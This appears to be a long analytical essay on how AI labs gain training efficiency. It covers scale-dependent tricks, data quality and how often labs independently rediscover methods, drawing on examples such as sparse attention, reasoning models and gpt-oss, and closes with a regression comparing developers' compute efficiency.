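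Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for that number by testing the period's main innovations one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position, improved efficiency by 1.44x. SwiGLU gave 1.17x, AdamW gave 1.67x over simple gradient descent, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05x. Together, all the tested changes gave less than 10x. The paper estimates from other studies that the untested innovations would multiply that by less than another 10x, which leaves the total below 100x for small models.

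They looked for the rest in tricks whose gain grows with compute. Before the Transformer, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The team trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $\alpha$ is the speed at which the rest falls. They found $\alpha = 0.093$ for the Transformer and $0.067$ for the LSTM. If a Transformer reaches some loss with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute $C'$ to match it, and setting the two curves equal gives

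$$\frac{C'}{C} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.388}.$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by $10^{0.388}$, or about 2.4. This fits the team's figures, which put the Transformer at 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM at about $10^{15}$ FLOP and 29x at about $3 \times 10^{16}$. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3x and 26x, or about 2.6 per tenfold increase.) If two labs adopt a trick like this and one has ten times the compute, that lab gets a multiplier 2.4 times as large, so sharing the trick widens its lead.

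The change in the ratio of model size to data is also worth more at larger scale. The older scaling law gave labs nearly the right ratio for small runs and an increasingly wrong one for large runs. The paper has a formula for how much compute the correction saves, which gives these values:

| Training compute | Saving from the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ FLOP | about 1.0x |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | about 1.8x |
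| $10^{23}$ FLOP | about 7x |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | about 18x |

A lab could have tested the new ratio perfectly at $10^{19}$ FLOP and concluded that it was useless. The values for large runs are well above the 2x to 4x that Ho and colleagues calculated, and rest on the assumption that labs would have followed the old law exactly at every size.

With both scale-dependent changes included, the team can account for a 3,360x gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of frontier compute in 2023. The two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else comes to about 2.6x over 11 years, or 9% a year. The version of the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, put the total gain at 6,930x and the two changes' share at close to 90%.

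These totals depend on a very large extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Even the 7.9x is outside the range used to fit the Transformer's curve, which included only runs above $10^{16}$ FLOP. Comparing the actual training runs at that point gives 5.9x. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the 3,360x ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is much safer than the total.

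Every leading lab already has the Transformer and a good ratio of model size to training data, so neither gives one lab an advantage. The important question is whether newer tricks also become more valuable with scale. In the team's experiments, a modern Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.093, against 0.089 for one that resembled the 2017 original. They treat this as almost no difference. But if the curves held from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would multiply the modern version's advantage by about 2.5, and the models they tested were too small to rule that out.

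*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides tricks into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. From published results, it estimates gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts, both of which it classes as compute-dependent. It estimates about 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which it classes as compute-independent. The mixture-of-experts estimate is probably much too high. The 11x comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3's total training time with that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and the two models differed in many other ways. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reviews more controlled comparisons and puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at 2x at most.

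Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, was about half as efficient as the baseline in the small model and nearly equal to it in the larger one, which fits their description of it as compute-dependent. "Compute-independent" is an odd label for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, because their gains fell from 1.84x to 1.42x and from 1.87x to 1.35x when the model only about doubled in size.

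Their numbers for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by their definition should give a gain above 1, but they report 0.96. The exact numbers therefore don't deserve much weight.

A trick's value can depend on hardware as much as on scale. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that a chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of its slower memory. In the same experiments, it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, even though it saves almost no operations. The method relies on how graphics chips arrange their memory, so a lab with another kind of chip can't count on the same saving.

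### Why multipliers don't simply multiply

Suppose a recipe needs 100 units of compute without tricks X and Y and 50 units with both, so the pair is worth 2x. How much each trick is worth alone depends on how the two interact.

Tricks X and Y might fix the same problem. For example, each might keep training stable in a different way and cut the compute needed from 100 units to 50, so a lab that already has one would gain nothing from adding the other. Researchers who test each trick separately on the old recipe would measure a 2x gain for each, and may wrongly expect 4x from using both.

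Or each trick might need the other. Perhaps X allows a higher learning rate, but only if Y keeps training from collapsing. With either one alone, training still takes 100 units of compute. Researchers who remove one trick at a time from the full recipe will again measure 2x for each and may again expect 4x from both. A rival that learns only about X gains nothing by copying it.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how often this happens:

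| Tricks combined | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four updates to the 2017 Transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| All changes from LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7x | 7.9x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, 50 million parameters | 3.65x | 3.48x | Sanderson and colleagues |
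| The same three, 110 million parameters | 1.92x | 1.80x | Sanderson and colleagues |

The team measured the gain from each of the four updates by putting the old part back into a modern Transformer. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. The old parts suited each other, so putting all four back at once did much less harm than the separate tests implied. Sanderson and colleagues instead added three tricks to a plain model, and the gains very nearly multiplied. Their tricks also change quite different things.

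The best optimiser can also depend on the architecture. Adam, from which AdamW derives, helps Transformers a good deal, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. A lab that tested Adam on its LSTMs in 2016 might reasonably have rejected it.

All this protects whole recipes better than it protects single tricks. A researcher who changes employer can bring the whole combination and the knowledge of which parts depend on each other, whereas a rumour usually concerns one part. It also means that a lab that already uses many tricks should expect a smaller gain from the next one than its paper reports.

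### Whether better data transfers more easily

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most progress comes from better training data rather than architecture tricks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data included vast numbers of artificial mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions.

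Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on far more text, and so with more compute, which makes the comparison less controlled. Millidge proposes a better test, which is to train an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data, with the same compute, and see whether the new recipe or the new data helps more.

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a very similar test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7x gain.

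Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each recipe and a fixed amount for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the better data mostly helped whichever recipe they used, as it would if data were fungible. But the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains suggest. If the separate gains multiplied, the newest recipe with the newest data would be 44x as efficient as the oldest pair. They measured 1.57x a year for the two together, or about 15x over six years.

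Patel and Han acknowledge two reasons their result may not hold for large models. Many changes to training recipes exist to stop long runs on thousands of chips from failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Data filtering may also matter less to a large model, which has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

A data filter can become less valuable as a lab trains on more tokens. Suppose the web yields 15 trillion usable tokens and a strict filter keeps the best tenth. A lab that trains on 1 trillion tokens can use the filter without repeating any text. A lab that trains on 15 trillion would have to go through the filtered text ten times, and might do better with a looser filter. The strict filter would then be worth less to the larger lab, whereas the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

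A trick's value also depends on what a lab wants its model to do. The Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse in Patel and Han's tests than the older OpenWebText. They think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. A lab that builds coding tools might well rank The Pile higher.

Copying a data method can be easy. UltraFineWeb trained a small model to predict which pages would improve performance, and any lab can do the same with its own copy of the web. Much of the newer data is harder to get, because somebody has to write it. Labs pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write questions, answers and worked reasoning, and Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which organise this work, at around $1 billion each. A lab that knew exactly which expert-written examples its rival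 had bought would still have to pay for its own, whereas an architecture trick costs little to use once a lab knows it.

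## What publication history shows about independent rediscovery

A lab can easily use an architecture trick once it knows about it, so secrecy only protects the trick if rivals can't find it themselves. Publication dates offer some evidence on whether they can. If two labs publish the same trick in the same week, neither can have learned it from the other's paper.

Close dates aren't enough, because both labs may have heard the same rumour or hired from the same team. A convincing case of independent rediscovery should meet three conditions:

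1. The dates are too close together for one lab to have copied the other.
2. The labs reached the result by different routes, since a lab that copies a trick tends to copy its incidental details too.
3. The labs shared no staff, and no common source had told them that the trick would work.

Some tricks take longer to copy than others. A researcher can try a new optimiser on a small model within a day, so four months is plenty of time to copy one but barely enough to repeat a large training run. A long gap between publications doesn't prove copying either, since a lab may find a trick by itself and publish it late.

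The table lists ten cases from most to least independent. Most dates mark when a lab first made its work public. Gopher is an exception, because DeepMind finished training it in December 2020 but only described it a year later.

| Trick | First lab | Second lab | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to selected blocks of text | DeepSeek, 16 February 2025 | Moonshot, 18 February 2025 | 2 days | Probably independent |
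| One scaling law for model size and data | MIT and others, September 2019 | OpenAI, January 2020 | 4 months | Probably independent |
| Chinchilla ratio | OpenAI or Anthropic, unpublished | DeepMind, March 2022 | Unknown | Possibly independent |
| Detailed methods for training reasoning models | DeepSeek, 20 January 2025 | Moonshot, 20 January 2025 | Hours | Independent of each other, but not of o1 |
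| Very large language models | OpenAI (GPT-3), May 2020 | DeepMind (Gopher), December 2020 | 7 months | Partly prompted by GPT-3 |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI (o1), September 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, January 2025 | 4 months | Prompted by o1 |
| Predicting protein shapes (AlphaFold 2) | DeepMind, November 2020 | University of Washington, June 2021 | About 7 months | Prompted by AlphaFold 2 |
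| Scaling law for data | Baidu, December 2017 | OpenAI, January 2020 | About 2 years | Built on the earlier paper |
| Muon | Keller Jordan, October 2024 | Moonshot, February 2025 | 4 months | Adopted |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 14 months | Adopted |

### Two attention papers in one week

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each proposed a way for a model to learn which parts of a text it can skip. For example, a model might divide 64,000 tokens into 128 blocks of 500 and have each token attend only to the 8 most relevant blocks, which contain 4,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the total.

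Moonshot submitted *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) to a public archive on 18 February, two days after DeepSeek submitted *Native Sparse Attention* (2025). The archive takes a day or two to post a paper, which may be why Architecture Digest's *MoBA* says that both came out on the same day. Moonshot couldn't have read DeepSeek's paper, designed a rival method and tested it in two days. Lu and colleagues also say that MoBA was already handling real users' long texts, so Moonshot must have begun work on it well before then.

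The two labs' methods differ. DeepSeek's gives the model a compressed version of the whole text along with a finer selection of tokens, and is designed to run fast on graphics chips. Moonshot's treats blocks of text like the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, with a router that picks a few blocks for each token. In slides on *MoBA*, Qiu relates Moonshot's method to Transformer-XL, an older design for long texts, and cites FastMoE, a 2021 program for training mixture-of-experts models. Qiu wrote FastMoE with several others, including Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot and had also worked on Transformer-XL. So Moonshot's people could have developed MoBA from their own earlier work.

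*Native Sparse Attention* reports substantial speedups on texts of 64,000 tokens. MoBA, however, lacked an efficient implementation for graphics chips, according to Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*. Their analysis suggested that smaller blocks would help the router find the right text, but small blocks ran slowly, so they wrote new code to speed them up. If Moonshot had copied DeepSeek, it would probably have copied the hardware design too, since that design was half of DeepSeek's contribution.

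The two papers have no institution in common. DeepSeek's university partners were Peking University and the University of Washington, while Lu and colleagues list Moonshot, Tsinghua University and two institutions in Zhejiang. The labs compete for the same recruits, so Moonshot may have heard rumours about DeepSeek's work, but it would have had to hear them early enough to build the method and put it into its product.

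This is the best case in the table, but it is open to doubt because the methods differ so much. The labs may have found two related tricks rather than the same one, in which case each could still gain from learning the other's.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla ratio

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training data grows. They found this in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of them at MIT, fitted a single formula relating error to both model size and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published similar curves for language models in January 2020 and added one for training compute.

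OpenAI's paper cites Baidu's as some of the closest earlier work, so OpenAI had earlier research on scaling laws to build on. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after OpenAI had completed its own work. If so, this is an independent rediscovery, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the timing.

The papers also disagreed about how to balance model size and data, the part that later proved most valuable. Baidu's results implied that data should grow faster than model size, and OpenAI's implied that it should grow more slowly. Two labs can therefore study the same question at about the same time without finding the same trick. DeepMind concluded in its Chinchilla paper of March 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

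Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. If he is right, three leading labs had one of the most valuable tricks of the period, but the published record shows only one discovery. That would be good evidence that labs rediscover much more than they publish.

But he gives no dates and doesn't say how they knew. Anthropic's founders, including Kaplan, had come from OpenAI, so Anthropic may have got the result from OpenAI's experiments. Either lab could also have heard it from someone at DeepMind. So anywhere from one to three labs may have discovered the ratio themselves.

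Knowledge of the ratio hadn't reached every large project, either. Google described its PaLM model in April 2022, a week after the Chinchilla paper. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Although Google owned DeepMind, it trained its largest model at close to the old ratio. It had probably fixed PaLM's size months earlier, but by Shlegeris's account some people at rival companies already knew the better ratio.

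### The ten months when only OpenAI had o1

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a better test of how long a secret can last, because outsiders know roughly when the secrecy began and ended. OpenAI's project, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. Shlegeris therefore counts ten months of secrecy. The press wrote about Q* during that time, so rivals knew OpenAI was working on something like it.

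The basic idea of using reinforcement learning on chains of thought was not secret. *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum comment, recalls countless discussions of it in 2022 and 2023 and asks why no competitor had tried it at a decent scale.

Part of the answer is that the method needs a model that is already fairly good. According to *Teaching AI to reason*, it didn't seem to work before 2023, because unreliable steps ruined the chain before it reached a correct answer. If a problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step spoils the result, a model that gets 80% of its steps right solves the problem on about 1% of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, it produces at least one right answer to learn from on only 17% of problems. At 90% per step, it succeeds on 12% of attempts and produces a right answer on 87% of problems. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore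 make the method work.

No rival released a model comparable to o1 until after o1 came out, even though conditions should have favoured rediscovery. Several labs had good enough models by early 2024. They also had the same published ideas, as the theory of multiple discovery requires.

OpenAI (2024) says in the o1 system card that it trained the model with "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain-of-thought", but doesn't specify the algorithm or the data. OpenAI also hid o1's full chains of thought from users. It did publish results, reporting that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, compared with about 12% for its older model GPT-4o.

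DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's o1, and Alibaba and Google showed reasoning models before the end of the year. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers were finding it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, suggests two reasons why rivals caught up only after the release. One is that the release leaked a few useful facts about the method, mostly because people could use the model. The other is that rivals hadn't been very motivated before, because they didn't know how good the results were or how much they mattered.

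Motivation probably explains more, since o1's release left a lot about the method unclear. For a while, many outsiders thought o1 searched through a tree of partial solutions before answering. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes how attempts to copy o1 later moved away from explicit search.

But the release did set off a "four minute mile" effect. As a rough illustration, suppose a lab needs $20 million of experiments to get a method working, and success would be worth $100 million. If the lab gives the method a 10% chance of working, it expects to lose $10 million and spends the money on something else. If a rival's product raises that chance to 60%, the lab expects to gain $40 million, so it has reason to run the experiments even if nobody explains the method.

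Greenblatt also says he heard from a credible source that OpenAI's staff thought other top companies had already worked out something similar, when those companies were in fact well behind. Shlegeris has heard the same, but the two are colleagues and may have the same source. If the story is true, it is a reason to be careful with insiders' claims that every lab has the same methods.

OpenAI might not have kept its lead for years even if it had withheld o1. DeepSeek had already published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, and it responded to o1 in ten weeks, which suggests that part of the work was ready. It might have produced R1 without o1, perhaps some months later, but this can't be tested because OpenAI released o1.

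### Two reasoning models on the same day

DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025. Labenz says in *Emergency Pod* that Moonshot's paper on a similar model, Kimi k1.5, came out a few hours later. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* also gives 20 January for both. Moonshot couldn't have used DeepSeek's report, and differences between the two training methods support this.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the method that DeepSeek published in 2024, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, mainly for being correct. The training procedure then calculates how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

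$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods train a second network, the value network, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO compares each answer with the others instead.

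DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to its base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training. But it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 on thousands of readable examples before starting reinforcement learning.

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) began with such examples, then used a variant of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits how much the model can change at each stage. The lab gradually increased the length of the chains and chose problems by difficulty. It later added a round of training to shorten answers, which cut their average length on the AIME by around 20%, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. DeepSeek's paper describes no equivalent stage.

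Both methods also rely on problems with checkable answers, and neither uses a value network or a search through partial solutions. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, scores an answer against the average score of other answers to the same problem. Moonshot may have found these simplifications independently, but GRPO had been public for almost a year. DeepSeek's November preview also displayed its chains of thought, so Moonshot could see what a working model's reasoning looked like.

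Neither lab worked independently of o1. Moonshot's report cites OpenAI for training a model to think through reinforcement learning, and RLHF Book calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". OpenAI had shown both labs that the approach was worth a large investment. R1 and k1.5 are good evidence that at least two other labs could work out the details, but not that either would have tried without o1.

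Moonshot followed DeepSeek by a few hours in January and by two days in February. That may be chance, but a lab with finished work has good reason to publish as soon as a rival does, before people credit the rival with the idea. If Moonshot did this, the release dates show that both labs had the work ready, but not that they discovered it at the same time.

### What held up copies of GPT-3

The pattern of a surprising result followed by a rush of similar models is older than o1. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier examined how other labs responded to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta was the first lab to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, releasing OPT-175B after 23 months.

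Publication dates make DeepMind look further behind OpenAI than it was. It published the Gopher paper in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but the model had already existed for a year. Cottier estimates that nine months of that delay were avoidable.

He found that compute was the biggest obstacle for rivals, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced engineers. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy. Including failed attempts and early experiments, he estimates the totals at $49 million and $6 million. Meta had newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and benefited from two years of published advice and free software.

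Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought that a lab with only about $2 million for compute would need people and hardware found only at the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million, it could make more mistakes and still succeed, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might be enough.

Ideas and data were not significant obstacles for most of these labs. OpenAI had published the main ideas, so rivals didn't need to discover them. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how long they would have needed if OpenAI had not published.

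DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and that scaling would improve them so predictably. One of Gopher's authors told him that DeepMind had already started work on larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The missing insight was therefore the main constraint for a leading lab, although a poorer lab would have run out of money first.

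Cottier doesn't think independent discovery played much part in the spread of these models. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have discovered either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 for another six months. His 90% interval runs from 1 to 18 months. A one-month delay would support the view that leading labs soon find the same things, while in 18 months OpenAI could have trained another generation of models before anyone caught up.

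AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had a similar effect outside language models. DeepMind demonstrated it at a competition in November 2020 and published the full method in July 2021. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. That description matches RoseTTAFold, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington described in June 2021. The group had seen DeepMind's results and heard an outline of the method, so it knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how.

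### Tricks that labs openly adopt

Many tricks are shared simply because one lab publishes them and others use them. DeepSeek described a mixture-of-experts design with many small experts in January 2024. Alibaba used a similar design in a small model that March and credited DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention in May 2024, and Moonshot used both ideas in Kimi K2 in July 2025.

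Moonshot's report on K2 describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, but some settings differ. K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, compared with V3's 256, and half as many attention heads, the parts of a layer that each perform a separate attention calculation. Moonshot chose these numbers by running its own experiments, which a lab must do if a trick's value depends on the rest of the recipe.

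Muon came from outside the big labs. Keller Jordan introduced it in October 2024 in an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Four months later, Moonshot published tests of Muon on much larger models, with changes to keep training stable. It used Muon in K2 five months after that. Zhipu and DeepSeek later adopted it.

These cases are good evidence that tricks spread between labs, but they don't show whether Moonshot would have invented latent attention or Muon on its own, since it had no reason to look for tricks it could read about. When labs publish more freely, there are fewer chances to observe independent rediscovery.

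### What gpt-oss revealed about OpenAI

Closed labs rarely let outsiders inspect their models. On 5 August 2025, however, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers could then compare OpenAI's design choices with the published literature.

Nearly every main part of the architecture was already public:

| Part of gpt-oss | Purpose | Public since |
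|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts Transformer | Uses only 4 of each layer's experts for each token | 2020 |
| SwiGLU | Changes a formula inside each layer | 2020 |
| Alternating full and short-range attention | Saves work on long texts | 2020 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents each token's position | 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shrinks the key-value cache | 2023 |
| Attention sinks | Let a token attend to almost nothing | 2023 |
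| Four-bit storage format | Makes the model fit on fewer chips | 2023 |

OpenAI said the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of its closed models, on reasoning tests. If so, an architecture built from publicly known parts was good enough for a strong reasoning model in 2025. This fits the view that leading labs have much the same architecture tricks.

But OpenAI chose what to release, and it may have built gpt-oss from public parts so that the weights wouldn't reveal anything valuable. The models use grouped-query attention, although DeepSeek had published its latent attention 15 months earlier. OpenAI may have tested latent attention and seen no benefit, or it may be keeping something better for its closed models, but we can't tell from the weights.

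OpenAI also didn't release the training data or code, where secrets would be easiest to hide. It did say that it had used trillions of tokens and reinforcement-learning methods similar to those for its closed reasoning models. If gpt-oss learned from the outputs of a stronger closed model, its performance would also reflect that model's secret tricks, so the release is useful evidence about architecture but very weak evidence about everything else.

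### Discoveries missing from the record

Published papers can make independent rediscovery look rarer than it is. Suppose there are 100 tricks, of which two labs each find 40 separately and only one lab finds the other 60. Each lab publishes 30% of what it finds, regardless of what the other does. Both labs will then publish about 4 of the 40 tricks they both found ($0.3^2$, or 9%). Another 17 or so will appear in only one lab's papers and look like single discoveries, along with 18 that really are. Only about 9% of the published tricks will appear in both labs' papers, although both labs found 40% of all the tricks.

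The error can also go the other way. If each lab rushes out its own version whenever the other publishes, both versions will appear for about 20 of the 40 shared tricks. With the 18 true single discoveries, that makes 38 published tricks, of which 53% appear to be rediscoveries. In both cases the labs found the same tricks and published 38 of them. Only their publishing habits differ, and nobody outside the labs knows those habits well enough to correct for them.

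Researchers also decide for themselves when to call their work "concurrent" with someone else's. Most are probably honest, but a team that saw a rival's paper halfway through its project may not know how much the paper influenced its final design. Dated code and experiment logs could help show which work was independent, but labs rarely publish them.

Failed searches are even harder to see. Suppose ten labs look for a better optimiser and two of them find the same one within a month. Their papers would make the discovery look inevitable, although eight labs missed it. A lab that tested the right idea badly and gave up would also be missing from the published record. To measure how often labs rediscover tricks, someone would need a record of what each lab tried.

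With full lists from just two labs, it would be possible to estimate how many tricks neither had found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose lab A has 30 tricks and lab B has 20, with 12 in common. B has found 12 of A's 30 tricks, or 40%. If it has found 40% of all the tricks there are, the total is

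$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50.$$

Together, the labs have 38 different tricks, which leaves about 12 for others to find. A also has 60% of B's tricks. On these figures, keeping a trick secret wouldn't protect B much.

The calculation assumes that the labs searched independently. If they instead learned 10 of the 12 common tricks from the same papers, that leaves 20 tricks that A found itself and 10 that B found itself, with only 2 in common. The estimate for tricks outside the literature becomes $20 \times 10 / 2 = 100$, or 110 in total with the 10 public ones. A has rediscovered only 20% of the tricks B found itself, so B's secrets look much safer than before.

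Easy tricks also make the estimate of the total too low, because both labs are likely to find them. If the labs specialise, say one in long texts and the other in data, they will have fewer tricks in common and the estimate will be too high.

A researcher who had worked at both labs might be able to list the tricks they have in common and say which ones came from papers, but publishing the list would probably break the researcher's confidentiality agreements with both.

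## How far labs differ in efficiency once compute is counted

Outsiders can compare what labs get out of their compute, even without a list of each lab's methods. If two labs use the same amount of compute in the same year and one regularly gets much better models, it probably has better methods. However, it is hard to find out how much compute each lab used.

### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly open-weight ones from a public leaderboard. They calculated each model's training compute as $6ND$ and measured its performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, after correcting for guessing. They left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on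 the compute these models use while answering.

They then fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's score as a fraction and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in one period, $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from one developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for each model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That raises a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

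To turn any other effect into a compute multiplier, Mertens and colleagues ask how much extra compute would have raised the score equally:

$$M = 10^{\text{effect}/0.789}$$

Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, have a period effect of 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. This gives $10^{0.877}$, or about 7.5x, for progress shared by the whole field. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year, close to Amodei's guess of 4x.

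There are two reasons to doubt the 7.5x estimate. First, the effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress between that period and the last one. Perhaps the progress had moved to reasoning models, which the sample excludes. Second, the estimate depends on which models are included. The same formula gives 2.2x when the sample is limited to the 122 models from ten major developers, and 51x when it is limited to the half of those with the most compute.

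### What the developer effects are worth

The developer effects are measured against a group of small developers. The table shows them converted with the same formula. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors, treating the 0.789 as exact.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61x | 41x to 92x |
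| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Alibaba | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2x | 0.6x to 8x |

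For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. On these figures, OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to hundreds of times as efficient.

The three estimates are close to each other, though. The largest gap, between xAI and Anthropic, is about 1.5x, or less than four months of progress at 4x a year. Much of the uncertainty is probably common to all three labs, because their models use far more compute than a small developer's, so a small error in $\beta_c$ would move all three estimates together. The labs could therefore be more alike than the ranges suggest.

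But these labs don't publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size and training data of closed models. If such estimates rest partly on how good a model is, the labs will look about equally efficient even if they aren't.

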